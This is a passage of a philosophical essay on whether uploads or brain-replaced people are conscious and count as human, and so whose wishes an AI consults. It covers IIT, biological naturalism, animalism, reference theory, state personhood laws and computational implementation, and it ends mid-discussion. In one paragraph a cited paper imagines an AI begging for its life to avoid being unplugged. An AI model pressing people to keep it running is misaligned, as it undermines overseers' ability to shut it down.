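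Block's *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026) distinguishes a role from its *realiser*, the thing that fills it. Fragility, for example, is the role of breaking when struck, and in a wine glass the arrangement of the molecules fills that role. In a brain, the computations are roles, and the ions, membranes and chemicals that carry them out are realisers. According to *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a summary of the paper, Block argues that popular theories of consciousness overlook a compelling alternative, that these realisers are necessary for consciousness. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum describes an earlier, more specific proposal, drawn from Block, that consciousness arises from the way brains convert information between electrical and chemical form.

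Block's positive evidence comes from experiments in which subjects briefly see three rows of four letters. Without a cue, they can report only three or four of the twelve letters. But if a cue picks out one row after the letters disappear, they can report three or four letters from that row, whichever it is. Block concludes that they consciously saw every letter but had access to only a few. If so, the *global workspace theory* is wrong to equate being conscious of something with having it available for report and reasoning.

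Other researchers dispute this reading of the experiments. Even if Block is right about them, the result counts against particular functional theories and does little to show that biology matters. Something in the visual system stored all twelve letters long enough for the cue to work. An accurate upload would have a matching store, and a functionalist could identify the rich experience with what that store does. Block has also argued from the *explanatory gap*, our inability to explain how a pattern of neural activity could be an experience. Mandelbaum, who is sympathetic to the biological view, doesn't see how the gap supports it, because biological explanations of experience face the same gap.

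It is also hard to say what a realiser is. An ion channel opens when the voltage changes, which sounds like another role, with an input and an output. Block accepts that this is debatable at each level but thinks that at some lower level there will be something that isn't computational. A fine-grained functionalist may answer that physics describes even the smallest parts by what they do.

If a realiser matters apart from its role, though, swapping it for another with the same role would change Ada's experience without changing anything she said or noticed. Chalmers's replacement argument targets this consequence. Block can accept it, since he thinks the argument assumes too much about introspection, but he then has to accept that no report from a patient like B could count for or against his view. Functionalists can't appeal to ordinary observation either. Every being we are sure is conscious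 has both the roles and the biological realisers, so studying such beings can't easily show which of the two consciousness depends on. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, concludes that both camps overestimate what the evidence tells us and that agnosticism is the only justifiable position. That seems right about perfect versions of B and C, where the two camps disagree most clearly.

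### The argument from self-maintenance

Some writers think consciousness depends on the work living things do to stay alive. Seth's *biological naturalism* is the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He doesn't require life to be carbon-based or rule out conscious machines, but he thinks such a machine would have to be more like a living thing than a conventional computer is.

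A cell has to take in energy and keep rebuilding itself, or it dies. Biologists call a system that continually produces its own parts *autopoietic*. An organism made of such cells must also keep its temperature, blood sugar and much else within narrow limits, and hunger, thirst and pain help it do so. A transistor does nothing to maintain itself. If wanting and feeling arise from the effort to stay alive, a computer that only calculates what Ada's neurons would do lacks what produces them.

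Daniel Dennett defended a computational view of the mind for most of his career, but came to take this idea seriously late in life. Abram Demski reports that *Incomplete Nature*, a book by the biological anthropologist Terrence Deacon, at least partly won him over. In a talk, Dennett compared a computer chip to a communist economy, because the power supply feeds every transistor regardless of how useful it has been. He compared the brain to a capitalist economy, because neurons have to compete for energy, and suggested that this competition might be essential to intelligence. Demski was baffled at first, because programmers have simulated competition in software for decades. Genetic algorithms, for example, breed new candidate solutions from the best ones and discard the rest.

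Demski's collaborator Sahil uses a thought experiment to try to show what such a simulation would miss. Suppose Ada is lying in bed, adjusting the blankets and the window to keep comfortable. Without her knowledge, an alien superintelligence scans her and her surroundings down to the molecules and runs a perfect simulation of them on its computer. The simulated Ada goes on adjusting her simulated blankets. But her existence now depends on the alien computer not overheating, and she knows nothing about that computer. Her thoughts about temperature concern only the simulated room. Sahil concludes that the copying has cut the link between her concern for her own survival and what her survival depends on, because the feature that lets a computation run on any material also makes it insensitive to the material it runs on.

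Demski replies that one can simply tell the simulated Ada about the computer. She can then worry about its cooling system as she used to worry about the window. Sahil claims only that reconnecting her would be difficult, and he expects it to be harder than Demski does. However, once she has been told, the simulation no longer tracks what the original Ada would have done, because the original never received this news.

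The same problem affects case B. If Ada falls ill, her devices may need different care from neurons, and doctors who don't know about the devices might damage them by putting her in a scanner. Demski thinks this exposes a technical flaw in some arguments for computationalism, which depend on the patient not knowing about the devices.

But having a mind doesn't seem to require understanding one's own workings. For most of history, people knew almost nothing about what their brains did or needed. If surgeons had secretly fitted Ada with a pacemaker, she would depend on a battery she didn't know about, and she would still want things. So the thought experiment raises a question about what an upload's wishes refer to, which matters to an AI that tries to satisfy them, but it doesn't show that the upload has no wishes.

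More demanding versions of the view require self-maintenance. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) argues that only a physical system that keeps itself going against decay has the power to cause things from within. In *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) distinguish felt experience from the underlying process of living through events, comparing the experience to waves and the process to the pool of water they move across. They identify this process with a living thing's effort to preserve itself, and argue that it makes the living thing a subject. If only one of two systems could stay plugged in, an AI that begs for its life or the incubator of a baby born at 36 weeks, they would unplug the AI, because on their view it has never been a subject.

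One can agree with Bekkers and Ciaunica about the baby without accepting their theory. They consider the objection that a machine might feel things without being alive, and reply that its experience would be so unlike ours that we should call it something other than consciousness, which settles the matter by definition. Their case also rests on a form of idealism, in which experience is fundamental and living bodies are how subjects appear from outside. Many people who favour a biological view would not want to accept that.

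On any of these views, C fails unless its hardware maintains itself. B is harder to classify. Ada's body still eats, breathes and keeps warm, so as an organism she is alive, but her brain no longer contains cells that maintain themselves. She can count as conscious if the organism's self-maintenance is what matters, but not if each neuron must maintain itself. A functionalist can ask defenders of either view what self-maintenance does for a mind. If it changes how signals flow, the devices and the upload can copy those changes. If it doesn't, the case for requiring it is the same as Block's and meets the same objection.

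### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT) also implies that an upload on an ordinary computer would have no experience, but it allows that other silicon hardware could have it. Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who created IIT, holds that consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, so a program matters only through what the hardware physically does when running it.

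IIT measures how much a system as a whole constrains its own past and future states beyond what its parts do separately. Suppose two switches copy each other's position at every tick of a clock. Cutting the connection in either direction changes what the pair does next. If only one switch copies the other, there is no connection back, so a cut in that direction changes nothing. The system's score, φ (phi), is based on whichever of all possible cuts makes the least difference. According to IIT, a system with φ = 0 is only a collection of parts and has no experience of its own. Where candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest φ counts, at whatever scale of space and time makes φ highest. IIT calls this system a *complex*.

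A second quantity, capital Φ, measures how much consciousness a complex has, in units called *ibits*. It adds up the φ values of the causes and effects that groups of parts have within the complex, and of the ways these overlap. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares systems of three on-off units that do exactly the same thing but are wired differently. One has a Φ of 21.01 ibits and another has less. According to IIT, a system whose signals run only forwards, with no loops, can't be conscious, however well it performs.

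Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, apply the theory to a simulation. Their example runs as follows, with the sizes as *Only what exists can cause* (2022) gives them and the values of Φ from Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*:

1. The target is a system of four logic gates, called P, Q, R and S. Together they form a complex with a Φ of 391.25 ibits.
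2. A small general-purpose computer, with 117 logic gates and a stored program, simulates the target. It is functionally equivalent to the target, so whatever the four gates do, the computer does too.
3. To find out whether the computer is conscious, IIT examines its 117 gates and the connections between them. For the computer as a whole, φ = 0.
4. The computer breaks up into fragments that are complexes in their own right, but their Φ is below 6 ibits.
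5. If the programmers load a different program, so that the computer simulates some other system, the fragments have the same causal structure as before.

The last step is the most damaging for uploads because, according to IIT, what little experience the computer might have is unrelated to what it simulates. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch apply the same reasoning to a detailed simulation of a human brain, noting that simulating a giant star doesn't bend space around the computer. They suspect that the hardware would split into many tiny complexes, partly because each component in a digital circuit connects to only a few others. This is an extrapolation, since nobody can calculate Φ for anything the size of a brain or a modern computer.

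Under IIT, then, the answer for C on a conventional computer is no. It could be yes for the same emulation on *neuromorphic* hardware, whose physical circuits connect to one another as neurons do. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that a silicon brain with a causal structure very like ours would be conscious "in the same sense as we are". The answer for B is therefore yes if each device affects its neighbours directly, as a neuron would. If each device is instead a small processor running a model of a neuron, its gates may form separate complexes, and the answer may change. An AI applying this criterion would have to inspect the chips, because moving an upload to another machine could end its experience without changing anything it said.

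Functionalists object to this. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) describes a tollbooth controller that passes through eight internal states. An engineer builds its circuit by labeling each state with a string of zeros and ones, then wiring components to produce the right sequence. One set of labels, chosen at random, results in a circuit with feedback and a Φ above zero in every state. Another results in a circuit with no feedback, which is not conscious under IIT. Since both circuits go through the same eight states and operate the booth in the same way, an experimenter could not tell from the tollbooth's behavior which one was inside.

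IIT's defenders can say that they predicted this, because they never thought consciousness depended on what a system does. But that reply relies on IIT's premises, which have strange consequences too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that, according to IIT, a simple circuit for correcting errors in data would be vastly more conscious than a human being if it were big enough. Tononi accepts, in a rebuttal that Aaronson published in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, that a large grid of simple components could be conscious, which few people will find easier to believe than that an upload could be.

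Functionalists can accept parts of IIT. Chalmers already requires the parts of a system to affect one another in the right way, and *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) leaves open whether a stored-program computer has the internal causal organisation that a mind needs. On that approach, functionalists should respond to the 117 gates by asking whether the computer runs the target's organisation or only produces the same sequence of states. The star comparison can't settle this question, because it relies on the unsupported assumption that consciousness resembles gravity.

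### Electromagnetic fields

Electromagnetic field theories make a different physical feature essential. When neurons fire, they produce a weak electromagnetic field that spreads through the surrounding tissue. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* cites work by Johnjoe McFadden, who proposes that consciousness is information that this field brings together. Each neuron holds only a fragment of the information, and the field can combine the fragments because it is continuous. On this view, B has experience like Ada's only if the devices generate the same field as her neurons did. C lacks that field, because a computer's own field reflects the layout of its circuits and a simulated field is only a set of numbers.

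The functionalist reply depends on whether the field affects the neurons. If it does, functionalists can include its influence in the organisation, as Chalmers did with glial cells. If it doesn't, the field never caused what Ada said about her experience, and it is hard to see why anyone should identify her experience with the field.

### Mandelbaum's case against optimism

Mandelbaum argues against the hope that engineers could upload people without first understanding how minds work, by copying the *connectome*, the map of neurons and their connections. This map leaves out serotonin, dopamine and the many other chemicals that change how neurons behave. Drugs can make a person calm, excited or sleepy, probably without altering the map. Even in a worm with about 300 neurons, such chemicals act on every neuron and every synapse. Mandelbaum doesn't claim to know which theory of consciousness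 is true. He also doesn't think the lack of a body is a serious obstacle, since anyone who could copy a brain could surely supply it with inputs, outputs and some objects to interact with.

Mandelbaum thinks this leaves two options. One is the biological theory, which implies that an upload wouldn't be conscious. The other is *subneural functionalism*, which holds that the functions that matter lie below the level of neurons, perhaps far below. He thinks that if an upload must reproduce every molecule, uploading will be out of reach for a very long time.

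This is a strong objection to the view that a wiring map is enough. It is weaker against case C as Sandberg and Bostrom would describe it, because several of their levels of detail include chemical concentrations. A model could represent the amount of dopamine in each region and its effect on the neurons there without copying every molecule. Mandelbaum is right that including the chemistry makes the project harder, but he doesn't show that every molecule must be copied.

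Mandelbaum also asks what an upload would lack without the relevant chemistry or experience. It might lose some of Ada's character. If she is full of energy and her upload is sluggish, it is doubtful that she has survived, even if the upload has her memories. An upload that models the chemicals behind her energy need not have this problem, but Mandelbaum thinks that what it is like to be Ada may be part of what makes her Ada. If the biological theory is true, no model would preserve that experience.

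Mandelbaum's argument about motivation bears more directly on whether an AI should consult an upload's wishes. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so if uploads have no feelings, they may have no desires. On many theories they would then have no beliefs either, because a belief is partly defined by how it combines with desires to produce action. Mandelbaum says that such uploads would be giant calculators that nobody knew how to control. If an AI asked one what Ada wanted, it would be consulting a record of her dispositions rather than someone with desires.

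Unlike a calculator, an accurate upload of Ada would act as if it wanted things. If its model included whatever drives her to get up, argue with her sister and finish her work, it would do the same things in its own surroundings. Mandelbaum could answer that acting as if one wants something isn't wanting it. But he allows that some beliefs are unconscious, and he says only that desire without feeling is "much less clear". So someone who explains desire by its role in producing action can credit the upload with wishes while doubting that it feels anything. To rule out those wishes, the biological view also needs the premise that nothing can want without feeling.

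## The view that body, descent or membership makes someone human

Someone could accept everything functionalists claim about an upload of Ada, including that it thinks, feels and wants things, and still deny that it is human. On this view, being human is like being a mammal. It depends on a being's body or ancestry, regardless of how the being thinks. Others say it depends on belonging to a particular group, though they disagree about what makes someone a member.

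### The animal and the person

John Locke didn't think every person had to be human, because his definition of a person requires only reason and reflection. He called a human being a "man", by which he meant a living body of a certain shape that continues one life while its matter changes. He wrote that if a parrot could discuss philosophy, people would call it a very intelligent parrot, and that they would call a creature shaped like us a dull man if it had no more reason than a cat. He thought a person lasts as long as they are conscious of what they thought and did before. So if a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body with the prince's memories, the result would be the same person as the prince but the same man as the cobbler. By Locke's standards, an upload with Ada's memories has a good claim to be the same person as Ada, but it wouldn't be the same human being.

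*Animalism* is less favorable to the upload. Its best-known defender, the philosopher Eric Olson, holds that each of us is a human organism. His main argument begins with the animal sitting in Ada's chair. It has her brain and nervous system, so it is hard to deny that it thinks. If Ada were something other than that animal, there would be two thinkers in the chair with the same thoughts, and she couldn't tell which of them she was. It is simpler to conclude that she is the animal.

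Scanning an animal and running a program doesn't move the animal. If the scan leaves Ada's body alive, she is still in her chair. If it destroys her brain and kills her, the upload (case C) is a new thing that seems to remember her life. In case B, surgeons replace her neurons with devices but leave a living organism, so an animalist can treat the devices like a pacemaker. Some of them now control her breathing, which may raise doubt about whether the organism is still keeping itself alive, but a conscious patient who depends on a ventilator is clearly a living human being. Animalists can therefore accept B while rejecting C, whereas functionalists accept both and organicists reject both.

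Many philosophers resist animalism because of what it implies about transplants. Suppose surgeons moved Ada's cerebrum, the part of the brain most involved in thought and memory, into another woman's empty skull. Most people feel that Ada would go with it. Olson says that she would stay behind, having lost an organ, and that the other woman would wake up with false memories of being Ada. But the objection concerns where Ada goes, and both women have human bodies. Someone who rejects animalism because of it can still think that being human requires a human body.

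Animalism is a claim about us, and it also doesn't imply that all persons are animals. Olson allows that there could be persons who are not organisms. Being a person may be like being a musician, in that an animal can be one for part of its life and something other than an animal might be one too. An upload could then have the full moral standing of a person without being Ada or any other human.

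### What the word "human" picks out

Even if Ada is an animal, the builders of an AI might have meant something broader by "human". Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed an influential theory of how such words come to refer to things. Speakers point to samples of a liquid, such as those in lakes and rain, and call the liquid "water". The word then refers to whatever shares the samples' underlying nature, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is. Putnam imagined a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, which he shortened to XYZ. He argued that XYZ isn't water, and wasn't in 1750 either, when no chemist could have told the two liquids apart. Arbital's diamond-making AI needed this kind of reasoning to conclude that carbon had been nuclei with six protons all along.

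The people around us are the samples for the word "human". If their shared underlying nature is a type of living body, an upload resembles a human only as XYZ resembles water. Many philosophers of biology think that common descent makes organisms members of one species. They reject a hidden essence because genes vary among a species' members and change over time. On this view, being human means having a place in a particular family tree. A perfect duplicate of Ada that formed by chance on a distant planet would not be human, while Ada's child would be, however unusual its genes. The upload derives from Ada through a scanner, and calling that descent seems a stretch. In case B, Ada has the same parents as before, so she would still be human on this view.

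But the samples share several natures. They are animals, primates and members of *Homo sapiens*, and nearly all of them have the mental organisation that functionalists care about, so pointing at them doesn't settle which nature "human" refers to. Putnam allowed that which similarities matter depends on speakers' interests. A functionalist can therefore say that people who want an AI to serve humans are interested in minds, and that an upload is to Ada as ice is to water, the same thing in an unfamiliar form. A DNA test would identify today's humans whether the word refers to their biology or their minds, so it can't show which reading is right.

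A single word can also cover things that differ in composition. "Jade", another of Putnam's examples, refers to two minerals with different chemical compositions. If uploads became ordinary neighbours, "human" might similarly come to cover both uploads and biological humans. An AI whose builders had defined its target using sample humans from 2026 would then have to decide whether the later usage revealed what they had meant by "human" or gave the word a new meaning.

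The theory also doesn't rule out programs as such. Putnam also imagined discovering that cats had always been robots controlled from Mars, and thought we should conclude that cats are robots, not that there are no cats. By the same reasoning, if an AI discovered that Ada and everyone else had always been programs in someone's simulation, humans would be programs, and the AI should keep serving them. An upload fails the test only because, as far as anyone knows, the people from whom we learned the word "human" are not programs.

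### Parties to an agreement

Arbital defended consulting only humans partly as a way to avoid a fight over who gets a say. For some supporters of coherent extrapolated volition, this is the only reason. They argue that each person would most like an AI to follow their own values, which already include concern for the people and animals they care about. But nobody can get such an AI without a struggle for control that could be a disaster for everyone, so these supporters think people need a rule they can agree on without much negotiation.

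"Every living human counts equally" is an obvious rule for people to agree on. Economists call such an option a *Schelling point*, one that people converge on because each expects the others to. On this view, humans belong in the *extrapolation base*, the set of beings whose wishes the AI takes as input, because humans can build the AI, permit it or obstruct it. Nobody needs a cow's agreement, so cows get protection only if some humans want that, and those humans may have to give up some influence over other things in exchange.

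"Human" is then shorthand for a party whose agreement the project needs, and whether an upload is a party depends on timing and power. Ada was a party before the surgery in case B, and her neighbours would have no reason to exclude her afterwards. If the parties settle the target before anyone can make an upload, C isn't among them, although Ada could make her consent conditional on including any future upload. If uploads already exist, and some of them run companies or do AI research, the reasoning that excludes cows would include them, because leaving them out risks the fight that the rule was meant to prevent.

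If membership depended entirely on leverage, it would also extend to a sufficiently powerful AI that nobody had modelled on a human, but not to an upload whose owner keeps it on a locked server and can switch it off. The criterion would therefore include some non-humans and exclude some humans.

Leverage doesn't explain equal votes among humans either. Heads of state and the staff of AI companies have far more of it than a subsistence farmer, and babies have none. Critics expect a real bargain to favour the powerful. Supporters answer that a simple rule of equal votes for all living humans is easier to agree on, since once one group wins an adjustment, others will demand votes for animals, future people or dead ancestors, and the agreement will collapse. That may be right while everyone can see who the living humans are, but uploads would blur that boundary, and the rule might no longer seem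 obvious. If babies get a vote because excluding them would be unfair, an upload on a locked server can appeal to fairness too.

Critics of this view imagine a society in which only a quarter of the thinking, feeling members are biologically human. Consulting only that quarter seems plainly wrong. Supporters would leave the problem to the humans' extrapolated wishes, meaning what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which could include admitting the rest. But those wishes might not include that, and an AI powerful enough to carry them out might leave nobody able to reverse the decision.

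A different kind of membership comes from taking part in relationships. Wareham (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood*, discusses traditions in which "a person is a person through other persons". These traditions often use "person" as praise for moral excellence, as when President Kaunda of Zambia called Margaret Thatcher "truly a person". Wareham focuses instead on the minimum required for a person's moral standing, and uses an account that bases this standing on the capacity to be both a subject and an object of harmonious relationships. Although the account appears centred on humans, Wareham argues that an AI could in principle qualify. An upload that quarrelled and made up with Ada's sister would be a strong candidate for this standing, regardless of its species.

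### Is this just prejudice?

If only members of our species can have a person's moral standing, an artificial being can't have it even if it reproduces everything humans do and experience. Wareham says that, without further justification, this position is "arbitrary, parochial, and chauvinistic." If Ada and her upload both feel pain and dread ceasing to exist, the fact that only Ada has cells seems a poor reason to protect only her.

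The best reply is to concede that uploads have moral standing but deny that this settles whose wishes the AI should consult. Someone can accept that uploads are persons, forbid anyone to harm them, and still build an AI that takes instructions only from humans, just as Norway can leave Swedes off its electoral roll without insulting them. This reply works well for an AI with limited power. But Swedes can vote in Sweden, and if one AI is going to shape the whole future, an upload it doesn't consult has nowhere else to vote. In that case, the reply needs some guarantee that uploads would be safe without a say.

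The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a bolder reply, that being human can give us a reason to care specially about human beings, much as loyalty can. In his view, we needn't show that humans matter more from the universe's point of view, because the universe doesn't have one. But loyalty doesn't obviously exclude uploads. Ada's sister may think of the upload as one of us, and the upload will seem to remember being human.

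### How state laws would classify an upload

Some American legislators have already written rules that would apply to case C, though not with that case in mind. Lawyers use "person" in their own sense. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) explains that the dominant theory treats anything with legal rights or duties as a legal person, which already includes corporations, ships and municipalities. A legislature could in principle add uploads, but several have moved in the opposite direction.

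Tennessee enacted one of the clearest exclusions in April 2026. According to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, a "person" in the state's code no longer includes artificial intelligence, "a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine". An emulation of Ada is a software program running on computer hardware, so the wording covers C, whether or not C is conscious. C's lawyer could argue that C is the mind that results from running the program on the hardware, and not either of them alone, much as Ada isn't just her neurons. A court would probably reject that argument, because the program and the hardware that together produce the mind are both on the list. The wording should not exclude Ada in case B, because it applies to hardware, not to people who have hardware in their heads. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 837* (2025), as first filed,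 also defined a "natural person" as a living member of *Homo sapiens*.

Utah's law, in force since May 2024, is less certain to cover C. The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars any court or legislative body in the state from granting legal personhood to artificial intelligence, an inanimate object, a plant, a nonhuman animal or several other things. The law defines a human being as "a member of the species classified as Homo sapiens", but it doesn't define artificial intelligence. C's lawyer could therefore argue that C's intelligence isn't artificial, because engineers copied it from a natural one and nobody designed it. The ban on inanimate objects might still cover C, since a computer is one, but "inanimate" doesn't clearly describe something that can argue its own case. The final item, a catch-all for other members of a "taxonomic domain", doesn't cover C because it applies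 to living things.

Liebman quotes the Utah bill's sponsor, Representative Walt Brooks, as saying, "It identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it." A law like that would clearly exclude C. But the law Utah passed is a list of exclusions. It leaves corporations as legal persons and doesn't require everyone else to be human. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals, calls the law vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025).

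Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would close the gap by defining AI very broadly, as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" and producing outputs by computational methods. C meets that definition even if it emulates Ada in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, since a court is unlikely to follow their distinction between emulation and simulation. The devices in case B may meet it too, because together they learn and solve problems by computation, and the bill has no rule for an AI system that is also a woman's brain. The bill goes further than the other two laws by declaring every AI system nonsentient for all legal purposes. A legislature can decide whether an upload may own a house, but its declaration doesn't determine whether the upload is conscious.

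The sponsors of these measures were mostly worried about liability and about chatbots taking human roles. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions AI systems that companies have appointed as chief executives and others that people have tried to enter as candidates for office. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, an Oklahoma representative says he wants to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Kentucky representative gave a similar reason for a bill in September 2026. These worries about products are sensible, but they aren't reasons to deny rights to a copy of someone's mind. The laws would do that only as a side effect of their wording.

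Some arguments against personhood for today's AI leave C's status open. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that human-like rights require the right kind of consciousness. They think current artificial neural networks probably have no consciousness, given their architecture, and that any they did have would be the wrong kind for personhood, partly because frontier systems increasingly work as swarms. An accurate upload would instead have the organisation of Ada's brain, and a single upload isn't a swarm. Extending their conclusion to C would require a further argument that a brain's organisation isn't enough for the right kind of consciousness when it runs on a computer.

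## When a physical process runs a computation and which details can be ignored

If functionalists are right, an AI trying to find Ada should look for her organisation, so it needs a way to tell whether a piece of matter has that organisation. A computation is abstract, like a number, while a brain or a chip is physical. *Implementation* is the relation between a physical system and a computation it really runs. Some philosophers have argued that this relation is so easy to satisfy that we can't learn anything about minds from it.

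### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Searle (1990) claimed in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time. He thought the wall had so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must have the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that runs in a brain.

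Hilary Putnam had already offered a proof of something similar in 1988, which Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out in detail. It concerns *finite-state automata*, abstract machines with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Take an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Putnam's argument that a rock runs it from 12:00 to 12:07 goes like this:

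1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from outside keeps changing it slightly.
2. Divide the seven minutes into one-minute intervals. Call the set of physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute s1, the set for the next minute s2, and so on up to s7.
3. Say that the rock is in state *a* whenever it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and in state *b* whenever it is in s2, s4 or s6.
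4. The rock then goes through *a, b, a, b, a, b, a*, which matches the automaton's run, ABABABA.

Any object that never repeats a state would work as well as the rock, and grouping its states differently would match it to a different automaton. With short enough intervals, one could label the rock's states with the successive states of an upload of Ada. If implementation required only such a labeling, an AI searching for Ada's computation would find it in every rock, along with every possible variant of Ada, including one who wanted the opposite of everything she wants.

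### Chalmers's conditions

Chalmers objects that Putnam matched the rock to a record of a single run. An automaton is a set of rules, and the rules also cover what would happen in situations that never arise. To implement it, a system must be such that if it were in any state labelled A, however it got there, it would move to a state labelled B. One could also object that "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" isn't a natural physical state, but Chalmers doesn't rely on this because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural groupings.

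The rock fails this test. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have entered a physical state that Putnam never labelled. And if the automaton has other states, C and D, that it didn't enter during those seven minutes, nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

Chalmers then repairs much of Putnam's argument. Suppose an object contains a clock, meaning a part that steps through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, meaning a part that stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting gives a new series of physical states, so there are enough to match every state of the automaton and satisfy every "if" in its rules. Most objects probably contain a clock and a dial in this sense. He therefore concedes that automata without inputs are nearly everywhere, but concludes that they are the wrong kind of thing to describe a mind, because they can only follow a fixed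 sequence of states.

Adding inputs does not fully solve the problem. Suppose one device prints 0 whatever number you type, while another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 anyway. If the first device also has a dial and a memory that records every input, its states can be labelled so that they satisfy all the rules of the prime-tester. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but accepts it. By the same reasoning, any system with Ada's outward behaviour, a dial and a recording of its inputs would count as running her automaton, which would make functionalism almost the same as behaviourism.

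His solution is to require the right parts, as in the definition of organisation that he used for the neuron-replacement argument. He calls an automaton with parts a *combinatorial-state automaton*. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the rules must hold for every combination of the parts' states, including combinations that never occur. This blocks the labelling trick because an object whose labels someone chose to fit a single history almost certainly wouldn't follow the automaton's rules if one region's state at one moment were combined with another region's state at a different moment. A brain in such a mixed state would still follow its usual rules.

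Chalmers concedes that even this definition has two faults. One is that it lets in some false implementations, in which every part records the complete previous state of all the parts. With three parts, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times as long. With as many parts as a brain has, the system would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of brain activity. No AI will ever encounter such a system, but Chalmers thinks it shouldn't count as an implementation, and suggests that a better definition might require a single uniform mechanism behind each transition.

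The definition may also be too strict, which matters more for uploads. Ordinary computers move data around in memory, so a variable that represents one of Ada's neurons may have no fixed location. An AI that required a separate region for each part could reject an upload (case C) because of how the upload's computer manages memory. Chalmers suggests handling such cases in two stages, though he leaves the details open. The computer implements a more complicated automaton, and a purely mathematical relation connects that automaton to the simpler one. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has since proposed a different mathematical test of which computations a universe runs, called the bridge transform.

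Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects to giving weight to things that didn't happen. He gives up Putnam's claim that every open system implements every automaton and defends a weaker one, that over a finite time every open system goes through the *trace* of an automaton's run, meaning the series of states the automaton actually visits. If a trace is enough for experience, then the rock would have experiences too. The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a related worry in 1989. Suppose someone cuts a connection in a part of Ada's brain that is idle at the time. The cut changes what would have happened if that part had become active, but not what does happen, so it seems odd that it could alter her experience.

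Chalmers acknowledges that Maudlin's argument needs a full reply but doesn't attempt one. This gap is serious for a theory of experience, but less serious for a criterion for identifying someone whose wishes an AI can consult. If the AI asked a new question during a replay of every state that Ada's upload went through in an hour, the replay would continue unchanged. Wanting something is at least partly a matter of what one would choose if things were different, and a recording contains no information about that.

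Searle accepted that a tighter definition of computation would probably avoid implying that every wall runs WordStar. His deeper objection was that zeros and ones aren't physical features, as mass is. People define a carburettor by its physical effects, but he thought something is a computer only because an observer treats its states as symbols. Chalmers replies that observers choose which automaton to ask about, but the object itself determines whether it implements that automaton. Most objects implement several. Everything implements the automaton with one state that never changes. A powerful computer might run the programs of two minds, in which case Chalmers would expect it to have two minds.

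That seems a good answer to the objection that which computation a system implements depends on the observer. But an AI could establish objectively that Ada's brain fits a thousand different descriptions, and its builders would still have to choose which of them describes Ada herself.

### When two states can count as one

Every description of a brain or a computer leaves out details. A chip designer counts a range of voltages as a 1, and the chip works because differences within that range don't affect what it does next. For one class of systems, an exact test determines whether a difference can be ignored.

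A *Markov chain* is a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Coarse-graining it means grouping its states into blocks and tracking only which block it is in. The chain is *lumpable* for those blocks if the sequence of blocks is also a Markov chain. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell proved a condition for this, which *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates. For any blocks Y and Z, every state in Y must have the same total probability of moving into Z. Their example is the weather in the Land of Oz, which is always sunny, rainy or snowy. Sun is as likely after rain as after snow, so a forecaster who cares only whether the weather is good or bad can treat rain and snow as one state.

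Now take a neuron with four detailed states, or microstates. In *a* and *b* it is quiet, and in *c* and *d* it is firing. The difference between *a* and *b* might be the position of some molecules. Here are two versions of the neuron:

| Present microstate | Chance of firing next, version 1 | Chance of firing next, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* (quiet) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *b* (quiet) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| *c* (firing) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
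| *d* (firing) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In version 1, a model needs only the states "quiet" and "firing" and the numbers 0.2 and 0.1. Adding details about the molecules wouldn't improve its predictions. It doesn't matter whether *a* tends to lead to *c* or to *d*, because *c* and *d* behave alike.

In version 2, the coarse model's prediction for a quiet neuron depends on how likely we assume *a* and *b* to be. If we assume they are equally likely, the model predicts firing with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. That is 0.2 too high when the neuron is in *a* and 0.2 too low when it is in *b*.

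How much harm this does depends on how the neuron moves between *a* and *b*. Suppose that whenever the neuron is quiet, it is equally likely to be in *a* or *b*, regardless of its earlier states. Then anyone who sees only "quiet" and "firing" can do no better than predict a 0.4 chance that a quiet neuron fires next, and in the long run the neuron will fire after 40% of its quiet moments.

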